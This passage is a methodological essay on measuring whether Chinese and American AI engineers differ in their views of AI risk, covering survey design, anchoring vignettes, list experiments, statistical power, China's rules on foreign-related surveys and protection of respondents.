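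Coxon's standing also differed between the two countries. To Americans he was an insider who had given up money to criticise two American companies, while to Chinese readers he was a foreigner from a company that wants to keep chips from China. A closer Chinese equivalent would be a researcher who resigned from DeepSeek or Alibaba and said in Chinese what Coxon said in English. Liu has shown that a Chinese developer can find a large audience for a frightening account of AI, but he aimed it at Anthropic and kept his job.

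## How the difference could be studied

Nobody has yet asked comparable Chinese and American developers the same questions. A survey could do that, but on its own it couldn't show whether people answered honestly or where their opinions came from. Researchers would also need records of what developers said in public, when they said it and what their companies did. They should first write down what each explanation predicts.

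| Explanation | Private answers | Public statements | Timing | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Similar among people in the same jobs | May differ if speaking out costs more in one country | Opinion moves in both countries after the same evidence | Similar precautions at companies with similar business models |
| Real difference | Differ, even anonymously and in the same jobs | Differ in the same direction | The gap survives new evidence and better Chinese models | Companies spend money on different dangers |
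| Talk for show | Speakers are less worried than they sound | Most alarming in front of foreigners or regulators | Warnings cluster around summits and inspections | Little safety work beyond what the rules require |
| Capability lag | Worry depends on how capable a model the person works on | Chinese statements resemble earlier American ones | Chinese warnings begin when models reach the same level | Precautions begin at the same level of capability |
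| Cascade | Depend on what colleagues seem to think | More uniform than private answers if people fear disapproval | Warnings follow other warnings more closely than evidence | May change without any new incident |

Private answers are the most useful of these because they can show whether people in the two countries really believe different things. If engineers in the same jobs gave the same anonymous answers in both countries, the contrast between their chief executives would need some other explanation. Timing matters most when two explanations predict the same private answers. For example, a capability lag and a lasting difference of belief both predict that Chinese engineers are calmer today, but only the lag predicts that they will become more worried as their models improve.

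The explanations in several rows can be right at once, for instance if social pressure exaggerates a real difference. Researchers should therefore test the predictions separately on each of the five questions. They should also test them on Americans, whose warnings can be for show too.

### Whom to ask

Technical reports on large models name many of the people who built them. Researchers could start with these author lists, invite people from every leading company in both countries to take a survey, and compare the answers of those who do the same work, such as pretraining or safety testing. If American companies name fewer of their staff, employees could forward the invitation to colleagues. Researchers should report answers from forwarded invitations separately, since people tend to forward a survey to friends who think like them.

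AI Impacts achieved a 15% response rate in 2023. At that rate, a survey would need 2,000 invitations in each country to get 300 answers. With a direct yes-or-no question, samples of 300 would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 percentage points between the countries.

That calculation treats the 300 answers as independent, but colleagues' opinions rarely are. Suppose the engineers come from six companies, 50 from each, and 5% of the variation in their answers lies between companies. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 300 answers carry about as much information as 87 independent ones. Adding 50 engineers from a seventh company would provide more information than adding 50 from the same six. But few companies train the largest models, so a study may only be able to draw conclusions about the companies it surveys.

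### What to ask

A question about AI *anquan* would collect answers about hackers, accidents and forbidden content all at once. It would be better to leave the word out and describe separate events:

- A model gives someone dangerous advice by mistake.
- A criminal uses a model to break into a computer network.
- A model produces text that the authorities prohibit.
- An AI system keeps running after its developers try to stop it, and nobody can shut it down.
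- AI causes the death of every human being.

Engineers could estimate the probability that each event will happen by 2050 and name its most likely cause. They could then say who should prevent it and whether slower AI development would help. The questions should not use the phrase "existential risk", because some Chinese writers use it to refer to job losses.

One translator would put the survey questions into Chinese, and another, who hadn't seen the original, would translate them back into English. Back-translation catches plain errors but can miss a difference in tone, so before the main survey, researchers should ask about two dozen engineers in each country to explain the questions in their own words.

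As a further check, researchers could randomly assign bilingual engineers to the Chinese or the English version. Any consistent difference between the two groups must come from the language, so researchers could then judge how much of the gap between countries might be an effect of wording.

### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes anchoring vignettes to correct for differences in how people use a scale. Respondents rate themselves, then rate several fictional people on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings of the fictional people show how each respondent uses the scale.

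They tried the method in 2002 on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted its ruling party out of office. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of "Moses", a fictional man who lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and suffers in silence. After the correction, the Mexican respondents' ratings were higher than the Chinese respondents'.

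A survey of developers could describe three fictional engineers, named to suit each country. Wei thinks about losing control of AI only when someone else mentions it. Chen thinks about it every week and has asked to move to safety work. Lin expects it within ten years and has quit a well-paid job because of it. The table shows how two respondents might rate everyone's worry from 1 to 5.

| | Engineer in Beijing | Engineer in San Francisco |
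|---|---|---|
| Self | 2 | 3 |
| Wei | 1 | 2 |
| Chen | 2 | 4 |
| Lin | 4 | 5 |
| Corrected position | Level with Chen | Between Wei and Chen |

On the raw scores, the engineer in San Francisco is more worried. Compared with the same fictional people, the engineer in Beijing is.

The correction assumes that respondents judge themselves by the standard they apply to the fictional engineers, but an engineer who is embarrassed to admit his own worry may not. It also assumes that all respondents understand the descriptions the same way. If Chinese readers took "losing control" to mean an agent that deletes files, while Americans imagined a machine takeover, the correction would introduce a new error. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for evaluating vignettes and choosing good ones.

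Busy engineers may not want to read extra vignettes. King and colleagues say that researchers can use a statistical model to correct everyone's answers even if only a random part of the sample sees the vignettes.

### How a list experiment works

Unlike vignettes, a list experiment can correct for people who hide what they think, because it lets them express a view without telling anyone they hold it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "There is at least a one in ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with.

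Suppose people in the first group agree with 2.1 statements on average and those in the second with 2.6. Random assignment made the groups alike, so the extra 0.5 must come from the fifth statement, which means about 50% of respondents hold the sensitive view. If only 30% admit it when asked directly, 20% of respondents appear to be hiding it.

A respondent who agrees with all five statements, or with none, still reveals their answer to the fifth. The four harmless statements should therefore include one that most people accept and another that most reject. The method also assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four.

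The price of this privacy is a much less precise estimate. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give a formula for its variance, which implies this standard error when half of the respondents see each list:

SE = √{[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)}

Here π is the share of people who hold the sensitive view and N is the total number of respondents. V is the variance of the number of harmless statements people agree with, and C is the covariance between that number and holding the sensitive view. In the past studies they analysed, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025.

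With 300 engineers and π = 0.5, the standard error is √(3.35/299), or 10.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 71%. This range includes the 30% who admitted the view openly, so even a real gap of 20 points could easily be missed.

| Engineers | Standard error, direct question (30% agree) | Standard error, list experiment | Hidden share a study would detect 80% of the time |
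|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.7 points | 10.6 points | About 31 points |
| 700 | 1.7 points | 6.9 points | About 20 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | 4.1 points | About 12 points |

Comparing two countries is harder still. With 300 engineers in each, a list experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the shares holding the view were about 42 percentage points apart. At a 15% response rate, getting even 700 answers would take about 4,700 invitations.

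Researchers can get a more precise estimate by giving everyone two different lists, only one of which includes the sensitive statement. This roughly halves the variance, so a survey of 350 engineers could be about as precise as a single-list survey of 700. Researchers can also ask the direct question first and give the list only to people who deny holding the view, which reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in published applications.

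In a survey of a few hundred engineers, it is better to ask most questions directly. With 300 respondents, a direct question will usually give a more accurate estimate than a list experiment unless dishonesty shifts the answers by more than about 10 percentage points. The list experiment is worth using only for questions where people have strong reasons to hide their views.

### Who would hide what

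Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport their views only when four conditions all hold: they have someone in mind, such as an employer or the state; they think that party could learn their answer; they believe they know which answer it would prefer; and they expect to suffer for giving a different one.

By this test, a Chinese engineer has more reason to hide support for Amodei's slowdown than to hide a fear of extinction. Engineers at Anthropic may have reason to hide doubts about the danger, so researchers should run the list experiment in both countries. If they ran it only in China, they would correct for concealment among Chinese engineers but not among American ones.

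Small changes in a question can also change how sensitive it is. In a 2007 survey in Kenya, the direct question and the list experiment gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from politicians, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had been influenced by the money when they voted. Similarly, an engineer may say that AI is dangerous but hesitate to say that his own company should stop.

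### List experiments in China

Researchers have used list experiments in China mainly to study trust in the government. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2023) surveyed 1,602 internet users in 2018, soon after China removed the term limit on its presidency.

| View | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 points |
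| Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 points |
| Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 points |

The last row leaves out people who answered "neither support nor oppose" to the direct question. The estimates are also much less precise than they look. The estimate of trust in the central government is based on about 1,000 people, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 97%.

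The results of earlier experiments varied widely. Nicholson and Huang cite a face-to-face national survey with a gap of 4 points and two online surveys with gaps of 25 and 28. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) describes another experiment, in which support for Xi Jinping fell from about 95% to between 65% and 70%. Truex is almost certain that surveys exaggerate support for the Party but says nobody has yet combined a good national sample with a valid technique for sensitive questions.

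None of these results can be used to correct an AI survey. Trust in Xi is about the most sensitive subject for a pollster in China, whereas the Party's own journal has published a warning about human survival, which suggests that extinction risk is less sensitive. Across three decades of list experiments on many subjects, Blair and colleagues found that the gap between answers to direct questions and list experiment estimates was typically smaller than 10 percentage points. If the gap is that small for questions about extinction, a list experiment with a few hundred engineers would be too small to detect it.

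Skipped questions are a simpler clue to self-censorship. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people skip sensitive political questions with how often they skip harmless ones. From this, Truex and a colleague estimate that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes about the regime. Among people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s, refusal rates are close to those in Western democracies, which is encouraging for a survey of engineers, many of whom are young. But the method misses people who give the answer they think is safest instead of skipping the question.

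### Chinese researchers at home and abroad

If a survey did find a difference, researchers would next need to separate the effects of upbringing from those of surroundings. They could compare Chinese-born engineers at Chinese companies, Chinese-born engineers at American companies, and their American-born colleagues. Suppose the average estimates of the chance of extinction were 4%, 9% and 10% respectively. The two groups at American companies would differ by only one point, which would suggest that the workplace matters far more than the country of birth.

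But self-selection could produce the same pattern if engineers who already fear AI are the most likely to move. Self-selection matters less if most engineers who move do so for higher pay or better access to chips.

The best remedy is to survey people before they move. Researchers could ask final-year students at Tsinghua and Peking University to estimate existential risk from AI, then ask them again two years later. If the average estimate rose from 7% to 11% among those who emigrated and from 4% to 5% among those who stayed, the emigrants' estimates would have risen by three points more. This comparison removes any difference that existed at the start. It would still mislead if the emigrants' estimates would have risen more even without the move, for example because they were already reading more about AI safety.

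Engineers who return to China could also help distinguish persuasion from social pressure. If they keep the views they held in California, their colleagues there may have persuaded them. If they soon express the views common in Beijing, social pressure is a better explanation, particularly if their anonymous answers stay the same. A work-visa lottery would come closest to an experiment, since chance would decide who could move, though many of the losers would find another way to go.

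### Building a record of public warnings

Surveys would start too late to show how opinions developed over the past decade. For that, researchers need a dated collection of Chinese and English papers, speeches and posts. They should first define which texts to include, such as every keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and every public post by a fixed list of engineers, so that the collection also covers people who dismissed the risk or never mentioned it. Wasil and Durgin instead looked for statements that acknowledge the danger. Researchers would also have to save posts as they appear, before censors or the writers delete them.

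Two bilingual readers would separately record each text's date, the speaker's employer, the intended audience and the answers to the five questions. They would also note any event or earlier warning the speaker cites. The percentage of texts on which the readers agree can be misleading when most texts never mention extinction. If each reader marks 10% of texts as mentioning it, they will agree on 82% by chance alone, so 91% agreement would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

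Researchers could then test whether warnings follow evidence or earlier warnings. A simple model is:

warnings this week = a + b × new evidence + c × warnings last week

The number c measures how strongly talk leads to more talk. If b is large and c is close to zero, people are mostly responding to events.

### When shared exposure looks like contagion

The model can easily show influence where there is none. Suppose a company discloses a serious incident on Monday. Ten engineers write about it that day, twenty on Tuesday and ten on Wednesday, only because they read the news at different times. None of them has seen another's post. If the researchers leave the disclosure out of their data, Monday's posts will seem to have caused Tuesday's. Engineers who follow each other online also tend to read the same papers and have similar jobs, so they would often change their minds at about the same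 time even if they never spoke.

Adding incidents to the model helps, but no list of them will be complete, so it is better to look for moments when people received new arguments or new permission to speak without new evidence. For example, the Chinese translation of a book such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made old arguments available to people who don't read English, while English readers already had access to them. If only people who don't read English then began to write about intelligence explosions, the translation probably influenced them. But a publisher may commission a translation because interest is already growing, so researchers would need to check the trend before the translation came out.

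The Qiushi article of November 2026 is another such moment, because it told Chinese writers that they could safely discuss human survival. Suppose the share of AI articles that mention the subject rose from 2% to 6% in China's provincial press over the next three months, and from 3% to 5% in Chinese-language newspapers abroad. The article might then account for about two points of the four-point rise in China. But Xi and Trump met three days after it came out, and coverage of the meeting would have affected the provincial press too.

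An experiment modelled on the artificial music market, with engineers in place of music fans, could avoid these problems. Researchers could divide engineers at a conference into a dozen separate online groups, give everyone the same incident report and ask for an estimate of the risk. In half the groups, people would see the estimates already given in their group. If estimates varied much more between those groups than between the others, the engineers must have influenced each other.

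### Legal limits on foreign surveys

Foreign researchers who want to survey engineers in China have to follow the country's 2004 measures on foreign-related surveys. These cover social research that foreigners commission, fund or help carry out, as well as surveys by Chinese teams that pass their results to anyone abroad. Social surveys include questionnaires, interviews and observation, so informal conversations wouldn't avoid the rules. The measures prohibit surveys that might endanger national unity or violate the basic principles of the constitution. They are still in use, and Chongqing's statistics bureau cited them in its licensing rules in June 2025.

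Each project needs approval. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' licensing guide, the national bureau decides on projects that cross provincial borders, and provincial statistics offices decide on the rest. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, Moonshot and Zhipu in Beijing, and Tencent in Shenzhen, so a survey of all five would go to the national bureau.

Organisations that seek certification to send personal data out of China must also notify the people concerned, get their separate consent and assess the effect on their privacy, according to Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025).

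A Chinese university would be the natural partner. It could keep the individual answers in China and send only summary tables abroad. This would reduce the privacy problem, but the study would still count as foreign-related research. Truex reports that international collaboration on large face-to-face surveys has become harder over the past ten years, and that researchers increasingly rely on paid online panels. Those panels contain few people who train large models, so they are no substitute here.

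Surveying researchers at conferences in other countries would be easier, but it would miss engineers who don't travel or publish. Studying the public record doesn't require respondents, so it could begin at once.

### Risks to respondents

Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble for a survey answer. But AI engineers are easier to identify than ordinary respondents. A table of the views of women on DeepSeek's safety-testing team might describe two or three people. An answer could also breach a confidentiality agreement, whether the engineer works in China or the United States. Chinese-born engineers in the United States may worry about both governments, their employer and their visa.

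Researchers can reduce these risks by not collecting names, IP addresses or payment accounts, and by combining small groups before publishing. They should also tell respondents who is funding the study. Many Chinese engineers would be suspicious of a study funded by Anthropic, while funding from a Chinese ministry would give them a reason to choose answers that please the ministry.

Protecting respondents' anonymity will sometimes mean giving up information the study needs. Researchers must know where each person works to compare companies, but the employer's name is also the detail that most easily identifies a respondent. If only eight people at a company reply, researchers should report them under a broader heading such as "private Chinese laboratories", even though that makes it harder to test whether colleagues think alike.
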